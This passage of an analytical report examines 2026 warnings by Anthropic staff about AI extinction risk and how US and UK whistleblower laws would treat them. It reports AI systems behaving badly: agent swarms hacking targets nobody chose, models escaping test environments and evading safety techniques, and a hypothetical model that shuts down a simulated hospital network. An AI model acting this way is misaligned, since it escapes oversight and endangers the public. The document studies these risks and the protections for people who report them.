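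The record supports the first half of that reply. The policy is a weaker defence, because a company that is open about the size of a danger can still loosen its promises about what it will do. Later in the autumn, Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI safety laws, complained that the policy's third version had dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

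Amodei (2026) gave his own answer on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, "including at Anthropic". His second was that, in the attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

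His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the sort of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise get in the way.
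3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

The next day Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." The blogger paddo, who quotes the remark, thinks the two men agree only about the diagnosis, because Coxon was open to a temporary ban, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". In a CBS interview published the same day as the CNN remark, Amodei called the speed of progress a "warning sign that we need to slow down", and CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026) used this as its headline.

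By November Amodei had put a figure on part of this. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes his promise that Anthropic will not use a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable during the first 14 days after training it. Häggström, who thinks the only safe course is to stop, could hardly find words for how inadequate this was. In the same follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice", arguing that developers can change the odds by how they build. He was describing a question that people had asked him years before, but his answer also serves as a reply to Coxon's charge of gambling.

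### What Anthropic told investors in October

A prospectus is a useful check on a company's other statements because investors can sue if it misleads them. Anthropic filed one with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October, before its first sale of shares to the public. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page document, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in the prospectus of the rocket company SpaceX.

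The key sentence on extinction in Anthropic's SEC filing is cautious. Anthropic tells investors that "concerns have been raised", inside the organisation and by others, that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). It adds that AI systems could take harmful actions at scale with no human involved. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that the company mentions existential risk briefly and in the passive voice, and considerably understates the danger.

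Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe" it. An investor who had read only the sentence in the prospectus could not tell whether a couple of junior staff or most of the leadership shared the concern. The State of AI, a newsletter, had predicted that if Anthropic underplayed the risk, the serving head of its alignment science would be on record contradicting the filing.

Anthropic is more specific about loss of control. Nolan quotes its warning that misaligned behaviour by the models it uses internally could lead to "models operating outside of our intended controls". Anthropic also reports that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, so its ability to measure their alignment may decline. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, highlights the company's admission that capabilities may advance faster than it can develop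 matching safety measures. Mowshowitz reads the core of the business plan as completing the loop of recursive self-improvement, because Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Coxon had accused the company of something very close to this.

It is hard to say whether the September posts changed the wording. TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026) reports that Reuters had seen an early version by the end of that month. Companies usually work on such documents for months. The phrase about concerns within the organisation could refer to Hubinger and Marks or to discussions that began years earlier.

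### The warnings set against the earlier record

The table compares the main claims from September with the closest earlier public statements by a company or its leaders. Two of the earlier statements come from *Core Views on AI Safety*, which Anthropic published in March 2023.

| Warning | Nearest earlier company statement | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| AI could kill everyone (Coxon, Hubinger, Marks) | The 2023 extinction statement; Amodei's 10 to 25 per cent for a wider class of catastrophe | Hubinger's own figure, for extinction alone and within a decade |
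| AI will soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power (Coxon) | Amodei's January essay, on a "country of geniuses" that could take over the world | Nothing of substance |
| The labs are racing towards self-improving AI (Coxon) | The same essay, on AI that builds its successor; Pachocki's forecast of self-improvement within a few years | The judgement that this is irresponsible |
| Models have broken out of test environments (Marks) | OpenAI's disclosure in July of the attack on Hugging Face | Nothing of substance |
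| Companies carry on partly because they fear less careful rivals (Coxon, Marks) | *Core Views*, where Anthropic defends building frontier models in order to study their safety | Marks' admission that commercial pressure is also a reason |
| Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (Hubinger) | *Core Views*, that nobody knows how to make very powerful AI reliably safe; Pachocki, that no lab has solved alignment | That Anthropic is "not clearly on track", from the person who leads the work |
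| The more senior the employee, the more concerned (Marks) | Individual leaders' own warnings | The comparison between ranks |
| Executives sound calmer in the press than in private (Coxon) | None | The whole claim, though without names or examples |

The most alarming claims in the warnings are also the oldest. Nearly all the new material is about people and their state of mind, and it takes up only a few sentences of what the four wrote.

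Coxon also told the Wall Street Journal that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already" (quoted in Parekh, 2026, *AI*). That date is unusually early, but the claim is a forecast, and Coxon did not say what he had seen at Anthropic that pointed to 2027. Four days after the thread, Amodei gave an even earlier date in his own warning about the internet, though for a much smaller disaster.

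### Three claims that may have been new

Marks says that senior people at the labs tend to be more worried than junior ones. Outsiders already knew that several leaders were worried, but they could not compare those leaders with the hundreds of people below them. They might reasonably have guessed that frightened junior researchers were struggling to get the attention of complacent managers. This makes the companies' conduct harder to excuse as ignorance.

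Its bearing on the danger itself is less clear. Senior staff may worry more because they see more, including results from unreleased models. Or they may have been more worried to begin with. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI largely over safety concerns, so Anthropic's longest-serving staff are disproportionately people who were already alarmed. Marks gave a general impression and no figures. An anonymous survey that recorded rank and year of joining would help separate the two explanations.

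Coxon's claim about executives looks the most like a disclosure. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) quotes him as writing that many of them "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible". No public record could have shown this, because it contains only executives' public statements and nothing private to compare them with.

There is some support for it. On 13 September Amodei said that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks, according to the headline of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). He was speaking about the industry, so this is not an admission that Anthropic lied. A closer example is a letter Anthropic sent to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. The company blamed a misconfiguration in the tests and denied that the incidents were evidence of misaligned goals, but later walked the letter back. Mowshowitz reports that the letter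 was one of several items on Calvin's list that Amodei agreed "could have been handled better".

But Amodei is a poor example of an executive who hides his fear. He had published a figure of up to 25 per cent and a 20,000-word essay that discusses the extermination of humanity. Any large gap between public and private statements is presumably other people's, and Coxon did not name them. The gap may also be one of tone, since a person can honestly say "serious risk" to a reporter and "I'm terrified" to a friend while holding the same belief.

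Hubinger's warning about the missing plan went further than the very old point that alignment is unsolved, which he had made himself in his November 2025 essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. An unsolved problem can still have a promising research programme that is meeting its milestones. In September, Hubinger said he did not think Anthropic clearly had one for superintelligence. Investors, regulators and customers could all use that information.

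The statement was also very short. Anthropic does a lot of alignment research, and Hubinger did not explain how much of it he thinks will carry over to superintelligence, or what would count as a plan. Another researcher might call the same work a plan with a low chance of success.

### Whether confirmation by insiders is information

The replies from Hubinger, Marks and Benton mostly confirmed what Coxon had written. paddo thinks their confirmation is what mattered, arguing that a resignation is one person's claim, while one that the alignment lead endorses "with a number attached is a disclosure".

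Confirmation can change what a reasonable outsider believes. Suppose that in August an outsider thought it equally likely that the talk of extinction inside the labs was sincere or that it was a way of making the product sound powerful. Suppose also that an insider is four times as likely to back the claim publicly if it is sincere, though this number is invented. One such reply would move the outsider's odds that the talk was sincere from 1:1 to 4:1, or from 50 to 80 per cent. Three independent replies would move them to 64:1, or about 98 per cent. These three replies were not independent, because the men were responding to the same thread and Hubinger had been Benton's manager, so the right figure is between 80 and 98 per cent.

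This calculation is only about sincerity. The outsider can conclude something about the danger from it only if he thinks the staff know something relevant that the public does not. They probably do know more about how fast the models are improving, but nobody, inside the labs or out, has much evidence about how a superintelligence would behave.

A company's beliefs about a danger can be news even when the danger is already known. In 1994 the heads of seven American tobacco companies told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Doctors had been saying for years that it was. Leaked papers from one of the companies, Brown & Williamson, soon revealed that the company had long known this too. Its general counsel had written in 1963 that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it.

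Unlike the tobacco companies, Anthropic had not denied the danger. Its chief executive had never told Congress that AI was safe, so proof that its staff are frightened does not show that he lied. That proof did make it much harder for a politician or an investor to dismiss the company's warnings as talk. It changed what people believed, but less than the tobacco papers did.

How much the warnings added also depends on the audience. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) described recursive self-improvement as a feature of a hypothetical future AI, months after Amodei had written that the loop had already started. Nearly all of Coxon's thread was probably new to most people who saw it. But it makes more sense to judge disclosure by what was already open to anyone who looked, because otherwise anyone who publicized an obscure public document,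 as journalists do every day, would have disclosed it. By that standard, the warnings disclosed the three claims about seniority, private fear and the missing plan, as well as good evidence that the staff were sincere, but not the risk of extinction.

### How the law treats old news

Legislators and judges have had to decide whether a person who repeats something already public deserves protection, and their answers differ a great deal.

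The Federal Circuit, the US appeals court that then heard nearly all whistleblower appeals by federal employees, gave the strictest answer. In *Meuwissen v. Department of the Interior* (2000), it held that the Whistleblower Protection Act covered only disclosures of wrongdoing that was concealed or not publicly known. Coxon wrote of the two companies, "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence." If he had worked at a federal laboratory and written this about its managers after its director had published an essay about the same work, the statement would have failed the *Meuwissen* test.

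The ruling was hardest on people who confirmed a colleague's account. The first employee to speak might be protected, but one who confirmed the story the next day could lose protection because it was already public. Congress overturned the rule in the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012, so a federal employee's disclosure no longer falls outside the law merely because it "revealed information that had been previously disclosed". Coxon's sentence would therefore not be excluded for repeating known information, but he would still have to show that he reasonably believed it was evidence of a breach of law, a serious danger or another kind of wrongdoing listed in the statute.

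Novelty matters far more when a whistleblower seeks a government reward. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects in a successful case with penalties above $1 million, but only for "original information". This has to come from the person's own knowledge or analysis, and the SEC must not already have it from another source. It also cannot come entirely from news reports, unless the whistleblower was their source. Analysis of public documents can qualify if it reveals something not generally known.

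Coxon's sentence about executives who "couch their phrasing in the press" is the best candidate for new information. He learned it from conversations at work, and because he was the source of the press coverage, that coverage would not necessarily count against him. The sentence has much too little detail to lead to a case, but it could be valuable if he told the SEC who said what, to whom and when, and connected it to a possible breach of securities law, such as a misleading statement to investors.

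British law takes almost the opposite approach to *Meuwissen*. Under section 43L of the Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker who tells someone what that person already knows still makes a disclosure by "bringing the information to his attention". Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. A British tribunal could not refuse to treat that sentence as a disclosure just because a reader had already seen the 2023 statement or Amodei's essay.

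The laws differ because they serve different purposes. A regulator that pays for tips wants information it does not already have. But a worker can lose their job as easily for warning about a known danger as for revealing a new one, so there is good reason for a law against retaliation to cover both.

### How the law treats opinion

Much of what the four people wrote was opinion, and British law is more demanding on this point. It protects a disclosure of *information*, and for some years tribunals tended to treat information and allegations as opposites. The usual example was a hypothetical one about a hospital, which a judge gave in an earlier case about an insurance broker. A nurse who says that nobody has cleaned the wards for two weeks gives information, while one who says "you are not complying with health and safety requirements" makes an allegation.

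In *Kilraine v London Borough of Wandsworth* (2018) the Court of Appeal held that an allegation can also contain information. To count as a disclosure, a statement must have enough factual content, and be specific enough, to be capable of tending to show one of the kinds of wrongdoing or danger listed in the Act. The court added that context can make up for vague wording. For example, a nurse's vague complaint becomes a disclosure if the nurse takes the manager to the ward and points at needles lying on the floor. Kilraine herself lost. The court agreed that her complaints of "numerous incidents of inappropriate behaviour" and "repeated sidelining" were too vague.

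Coxon's "Neither company is acting responsibly" would fail this test on its own because it contains no checkable fact. But a tribunal would read it with the rest of the thread, where he says the companies are irresponsible because they are hurrying to build self-improving systems while their own staff believe such systems could kill everyone. That claim has some factual content, and Hubinger's sentence about the missing plan has more, although he accused nobody.

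In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about opinions in a company's registration statement, the US Supreme Court pointed out that anyone who states an opinion also asserts one fact, that they hold it. An opinion can also mislead if the company leaves out facts about the basis for it that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. Nobody can show today whether Hubinger's 10 per cent is right, but it is possible to show whether he and his colleagues believe it. If a company told investors that it thought the risk was remote while its leaders privately put it at one in ten, that estimate would be a fact about the company, and an employee who revealed it would be disclosing information.

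## When a danger that breaks no law is covered

An insider can reveal something new and alarming without revealing an offence. None of the September speakers accused Anthropic of breaking a law, and no US federal statute forbids a company from training a model that its own staff think might kill people. Many whistleblower protection laws cover only reports of illegal conduct, so an employee who gives such a warning may have no protection, even if they have good grounds for it.

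Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, illustrate the problem with a hypothetical company. A routine safety test shows that its newest model, with a little coaxing, will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think anyone could get around, releases the model and misrepresents the test results in public. After a disaster, an enterprising prosecutor might find a broad criminal law that fits. Before one, nobody can be confident that the company has done anything illegal, so an employee who told a government agency in confidence could lose their job and have no remedy. (California has since made the misrepresentation unlawful, though not the release itself.)

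This happens with new technologies generally. Bullock and Arnold give the example of Napster, the music-sharing service founded in 1999, whose legality was unclear at first. By the time the courts ruled on it, successors using slightly different technology had appeared, and the Supreme Court did not rule on those until 2005.

### California's general whistleblower law

OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, so most of their staff would look first to California Labor Code § 1102.5. It bars employers from retaliating against employees for reporting a problem to the authorities, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate or correct it. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the report discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation.

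The employee can be wrong about the law but must have some law in mind. Suppose Coxon had told his manager in August that the next training run might produce a system nobody could control, and the manager had fired him for it. However great the danger, Section 1102.5 would have protected him only if he reasonably believed that the training run would break a particular rule.

*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, identifies two more weaknesses. Section 1102.5 leaves out contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with billions in revenue. An employee can also sue for damages, which is probably the greater deterrent.

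### The federal test of substantial and specific danger

For decades, the Whistleblower Protection Act has protected federal employees who disclose information that they reasonably believe is evidence of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", whether or not anyone has broken a law. It does not cover the staff of private companies. But legislators borrowed its wording for later AI laws and bills, and courts interpreting those laws will probably look at how judges have read the original.

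The leading case is that of Teresa Chambers, who was chief of the United States Park Police, the force that patrols parks, monuments and some main roads around Washington. In 2003 she told a Washington Post reporter that her force was too small. She said that traffic accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway and that the road now often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. The Department of the Interior put her on leave within days of the article and dismissed her the next year.

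The board that hears federal employees' appeals first ruled against Chambers because it saw her as taking part in a policy disagreement about which reasonable people might differ. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit held that the board had applied the wrong standard. An employee who alleges gross mismanagement must show more than a debatable policy choice, but one who discloses a danger to the public does not lose protection merely because a policy caused the danger.

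Congress added a similar distinction to the statute in 2012. The law does not protect an employee who only objects to a lawful policy decision, but it does protect one who reasonably believes that the decision creates a substantial and specific danger. Coxon's view that no private company should enter the "endgame" is, by itself, a policy disagreement. To meet the federal test, he would have to connect that view to a danger that satisfies the test's other requirements.

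When the case returned to the court, it applied three factors, which it set out in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010):

1. how likely the danger is to cause harm;
2. when the harm may occur;
3. the nature of the harm, meaning its potential consequences.

The likelihood and timing of a danger affect whether it is *specific*, and the nature of the harm affects whether it is *substantial*. The court wrote that a disclosure should not be protected if harm could result only under "speculative or improbable conditions", and that a harm in the near future counts for much more than one in the distant future. It also quoted the board's rule against protecting warnings of a "negligible, remote, or ill-defined peril" that involves no particular person, place or thing.

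Chambers' sentence about the parkway easily qualified as a disclosure of danger because she had named the road, the cause and the consequence, and the accidents had already happened. Her sentence about having asked for $8 million more in next year's budget did not qualify. She argued that the lack of money caused the danger, but the budget figure was not itself a disclosure of danger. The court did not need to rule on her vaguer remark that there were no longer enough officers to protect the city's green spaces. If a court assessed Coxon's thread statement by statement in the same way, it could protect some posts and not others.

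Earlier cases the court cited show how much detail judges expect. One employee had coughed up blood after sandblasting at an Air Force site and said that others were breathing the same dust. A designer of body armour for soldiers reported that real anti-personnel mines were much more powerful than the ones he had been told to design for. An employee of the agency that transports nuclear weapons objected to a plan to hand safety management to people without the right training, and explained in detail what the training involved and why it mattered.

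The nuclear case is the most useful for AI. The Federal Circuit let the employee's complaint go forward because she could explain how a particular decision would make an accident more likely, even though no weapon had gone off and the agency had only proposed the change. The court had also written, rather sweepingly, that a danger "only potentially arising in the future" does not qualify, but its ruling suggests that a future danger can qualify if the employee can explain how it could happen. The court decided only that the board should hear her case.

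### What counts as a reasonable belief

The court took its test of belief from an earlier case, *Lachance v. White* (1999). An employee's belief passes the test if a disinterested observer could reasonably reach the same conclusion from the essential facts that the employee knew or could easily have found out. In *Lachance* the court added that an employee's subjective view is not enough, even if other employees share it.

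Coxon's colleagues Hubinger, Marks and Benton all agreed with him about the danger, but under *Lachance* their agreement would not be enough. They would also have to supply facts that could persuade someone with no connection to Anthropic.

Expertise helps show that a belief is reasonable, and the Federal Circuit counted Chambers' knowledge of public safety in her favor. *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators (Ganz and Koch, 2026), defines a reasonable belief as one that a person with similar expertise would hold in the same circumstances. By that standard, Hubinger's belief about alignment would get more weight than Coxon's.

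### New York's rule for private employees

New York already applies the danger test to private companies. Section 740 of its Labor Law protects a worker who tells a supervisor or a public body about an activity, policy or practice that the worker reasonably believes either breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Until 2022, the law required both a violation and a danger. The legislature changed it so that either is enough, and extended protection to former employees and many independent contractors.

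New York's law sets no minimum number of deaths. LawAI notes that it covers a risk of significant harm to even one person. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) single out New York as the exception among states, which mostly protect only reports of violations. If Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical employee had worked in New York and reported the test results to a public body, the law would very likely have protected them.

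A forecast of extinction could still be too general to qualify in New York. The state's law uses the same phrase as Congress, "substantial and specific" danger, and a worker has to point to something the employer does. Marks warned about the AI industry in general. To be covered there, he would have to warn about a practice of his own company.

### California's SB 53

California took a different approach in *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), which the governor signed that September. The law applies to "frontier developers", defined as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have passed that threshold. Anthropic has very probably passed it since, given the strength of the models it has released in 2026.

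SB 53 is the first of these laws to describe the kind of danger that worries AI researchers. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that the company's work on a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

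- gives expert-level help to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people could easily get elsewhere, lawful federal government activity, and harm the model did not materially contribute to. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

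Under California's law, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, so the risk alone is not enough. California has therefore added its own threshold to a test very close to the federal one. Sayidali and colleagues call the federal approach considerably broader. LawAI worries that employees will keep quiet if they can't calculate whether a new kind of danger would harm 49 people or 51.

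The employee may report the danger to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The company may not punish the employee for reporting or enforce a contract that prevents it. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. The court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and can award legal fees to an employee who wins.

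Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company, send them monthly updates on the investigation, and pass the reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter. An employee needs only a good-faith belief that the danger exists to use this channel. LawAI points out that if the company discovered who had sent an anonymous report, an employee who was sincere but lacked reasonable cause could have no claim under this part of the law, despite having used the channel properly.

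Human extinction would exceed the 50-person threshold, and a superintelligence that killed everyone would presumably have evaded its developer's control. The "single incident" requirement is harder to apply, because Coxon wrote of systems that acquire power and resources, which might happen through thousands of separate events over several years. A court could treat the original loss of control as the incident and everything afterwards as its result, but no court has yet had to decide.

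### Whether SB 53 covers a pretraining researcher

SB 53 covers only some employees who report a danger that breaks no law. A *covered employee* is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures someone, and theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) if this causes injury or property damage. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

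Hubinger and Marks almost certainly qualify, since their jobs are to make models safe and to oversee them. Coxon probably does not, because his field, pretraining, makes models capable, and nothing he has said publicly suggests that Anthropic made him responsible for preventing incidents.

The legislature's definition can arguably be read more broadly. LawAI points out that anyone who works on information security is in some sense responsible for addressing the risk that somebody steals the weights, so the definition could cover a large share of a lab's staff. A pretraining researcher could make a similar argument if their duties include watching a training run for signs of deception or controlling who can copy the weights. But a researcher who only chooses data and tunes the training process would have to argue that everyone who builds a dangerous thing is responsible for managing its risk,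 which would make the definition almost pointless.

The bill's history also counts against Coxon. According to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, early drafts covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, but a final amendment narrowed this. A judge could reasonably conclude that legislators considered protecting people like him and decided against it.

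Among the September speakers, SB 53 gives stronger rights to those who opposed Anthropic less, almost without exception. It gives the fullest rights to Hubinger, who defended the company, and probably denies them to Coxon, who accused it of gambling with people's lives. This makes some sense, because safety staff can judge the danger better. But a company's safety and training teams could disagree about a model, and SB 53 protects only the safety team for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

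Coxon could still have relied on section 1102.5, which became more useful when SB 53 imposed new duties on companies. A frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement is reasonable and made in good faith. Any employee may report a suspected breach of this rule to a government agency. Coxon's claim about executives' private fears could therefore help him under California law too, if he could identify a company statement that was misleading about Anthropic's own models rather than about a future superintelligence.

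A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework and comply with it, so an employee can report that it has ignored its own rules. But the company may weaken the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days, and an employee who thinks the new version is reckless has no violation to report.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The main federal proposal, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would close several of these gaps. Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with five other senators from both parties. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whether or not their jobs concern safety, so Coxon would qualify even after resigning.

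The bill lets them report anything they reasonably believe is an *AI security vulnerability* or an *AI violation*. An AI security vulnerability is a security failure that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI. An AI violation is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

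Workers could report the danger to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, or any member or committee of Congress. They could also tell a supervisor or a colleague with the power to deal with it. A worker whose employer retaliated could file a complaint with the Department of Labor, then ask for a jury trial in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. A worker who won would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation including legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the worker into arbitration first.

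Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, found no precedent in federal whistleblower law for the bill's phrase "failure to appropriately respond", and they want Congress to delete it. As they read the bill, a worker would have to establish both that the danger exists and that the company responded inadequately. Nobody knows what an appropriate response is, and a company could cite almost any precaution as evidence that it had made one.

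These words would again raise the question of opposition to the employer. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best. If he told a senator the same, he would be describing a danger without alleging a failure, and the bill might not protect him. Coxon could argue that the only appropriate response to a danger of this size is to stop, and that Anthropic has not stopped. A judge would then have to decide whether a safety programme that its own leader considers sincere but insufficient is an appropriate response to possible human extinction, and courts are not well equipped to decide that.

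The wording helpfully directs attention to what the company did wrong. But it would exclude an employee who reports a serious danger before the company has had time to respond, which is when a report would be most useful.

The bill had not become law by late summer 2026. In June, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as introduced. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 organisations had urged the chairman of the Senate's health and labour committee, which has jurisdiction, to support the bill. Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democratic senator, also offered nearly identical provisions in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In August, Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment was the proposal's best chance of a vote.

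### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a more ambitious bill, would regulate the labs directly but has no whistleblower protections. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to two committees. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside audits, and would let the secretary of commerce suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. None of the nine sections in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) protects employees from retaliation.

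The omission was apparently deliberate, because the preceding draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, had a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the new bill, calls those provisions the best-thought-out part of the earlier draft. It also describes the omission as odd, since the FRONTIER Act creates a confidential channel for the public to report incidents. An employee could use the channel, but the bill would not stop the company from firing them for it. Obernolte also sponsors the House version of Grassley's bill, so he may expect that bill to protect whistleblowers instead.

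The FRONTIER Act could also change what California's law covers. It would bar states from imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on AI developers, and the summary lists SB 53 among its targets. It is unclear whether SB 53's employee protections would survive, because they are in a separate part of the law and concern employment. Section 1102.5 should survive because it applies to every industry. It covers violations of federal statutes, so Californian employees could at least report breaches of the FRONTIER Act.

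### Hubinger's estimate and an invented safety report

A numerical example shows what matters under the federal factors. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. If the chance over the decade were exactly 10 per cent and the risk were the same each year, the annual risk *r* would satisfy (1 − *r*)¹⁰ = 0.9, which makes *r* about 1.05 per cent. With about 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths would be 800 million over the decade, including about 84 million in the first year.

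Suppose a safety evaluator at an AI company reports on a model called Larch. In a test, the evaluator told Larch to tidy the records of a simulated hospital. In 14 of 50 runs, Larch left its test environment without being asked and shut down the hospital's simulated network. The company plans to release Larch in two weeks without fixing the fault. The evaluator thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that Larch will do the same to a real hospital group's network within a year, and that about 60 patients would die if it did. The expected number of deaths is 5 per cent of 60, or three.

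| Part of the federal test | Hubinger's estimate | The report on Larch |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of harm | Arguable: 10 per cent is high for a catastrophe, but no test or past case produced the number | Probably met: 14 failures in 50 runs support the estimate |
| When the harm may occur | Probably not met: about 1 per cent in the next year, spread over a decade | Met: the danger begins in two weeks |
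| Nature of the harm | Met: the worst possible | Met: about 60 deaths |
| A particular person, place or thing | Not met: a superintelligence that nobody has built | Met: a named model with a known fault |
| A disinterested observer could agree | Uncertain: experts who know much the same facts differ enormously | Met if the test records are genuine |

The report on Larch would very probably qualify, but Hubinger's estimate, stated alone, probably would not, even though it implies more than 250 million times as many expected deaths. The test can produce this result because the court did not multiply probability by harm. The nature of the harm makes a danger substantial, but the danger must also be specific, however many deaths it could cause.

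Assuming a constant annual rate favours Hubinger's case on timing. He thinks the risk from present models is low, so most of his 10 per cent must come later. If there were no risk for the first three years and an equal risk in each of the remaining seven, the annual risk in those seven would be about 1.5 per cent. But if recursive self-improvement is as far along as Anthropic says, the dangerous years could come sooner.

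The other laws would give mostly similar results. SB 53 would protect the evaluator, who assesses this kind of risk for a living, but only if the employee could reasonably expect more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. If 40 patients were at risk and no large property damage was expected, the same report would fall outside SB 53 but still satisfy New York's law. Under Grassley's bill, the planned release would count as the failure to respond. But if the company delayed Larch for a week and added a filter, it could claim to have responded appropriately, and the evaluator would have to explain why the filter was not enough.

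### Whether a probability estimate can be a reasonable belief

The usual examples of reasonable belief concern facts that someone can check later, such as whether managers deleted test results. If humanity survives to 2036, that will not show that Hubinger's 10 per cent estimate of extinction was wrong, because he gave survival a 90 per cent chance.

An employee's estimate can pass the test even if many other researchers put the risk far lower, because the test is whether a disinterested observer *could* reasonably agree. The observer does not have to accept the exact figure. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 0.1 per cent would still calculate 8 million expected deaths and could agree with Hubinger that the danger was substantial.

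The grounds for the estimate matter more than the number. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below about one in 10,000 a year. An engineer who reported that a plant's risk was 1 per cent a year, 100 times the target, would have a good claim to protection. Hubinger's annual figure is also about 1 per cent, but nobody has a failure rate for superintelligences on which to base such an estimate. The engineer, by contrast, can show which pumps might fail, how often similar pumps have failed and what happens next, and another engineer can check each step.

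Hubinger has some relevant evidence. He knows which alignment methods Anthropic has tried, how well they work on present models, and why he thinks they may not work on much stronger ones. AI systems have already broken out of test environments and attacked real companies. A court could ask whether these facts reasonably support a belief that the danger is serious, without deciding whether the chance is 10 per cent or 2 per cent. His sentence about the missing plan would then support his claim more than the percentage that made the headlines.

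### How specific a warning should have to be

There is a strong case for protecting warnings about uncertain dangers. The parkway standard works well for traffic because accidents are common and each does limited harm, so a police chief can wait for the numbers to rise before speaking. A warning about extinction is useful only before it happens. A rule that favours harm that has already happened, or is about to, therefore gives the least protection to warnings about disasters that happen only once.

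The attack on Hugging Face shows how quickly a speculative danger can become concrete. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the attack and told a government body. It is unclear whether existing law would have protected that employee. Before July, a company lawyer could have argued that the danger of models breaking out of a security test and attacking another firm was remote and ill-defined.

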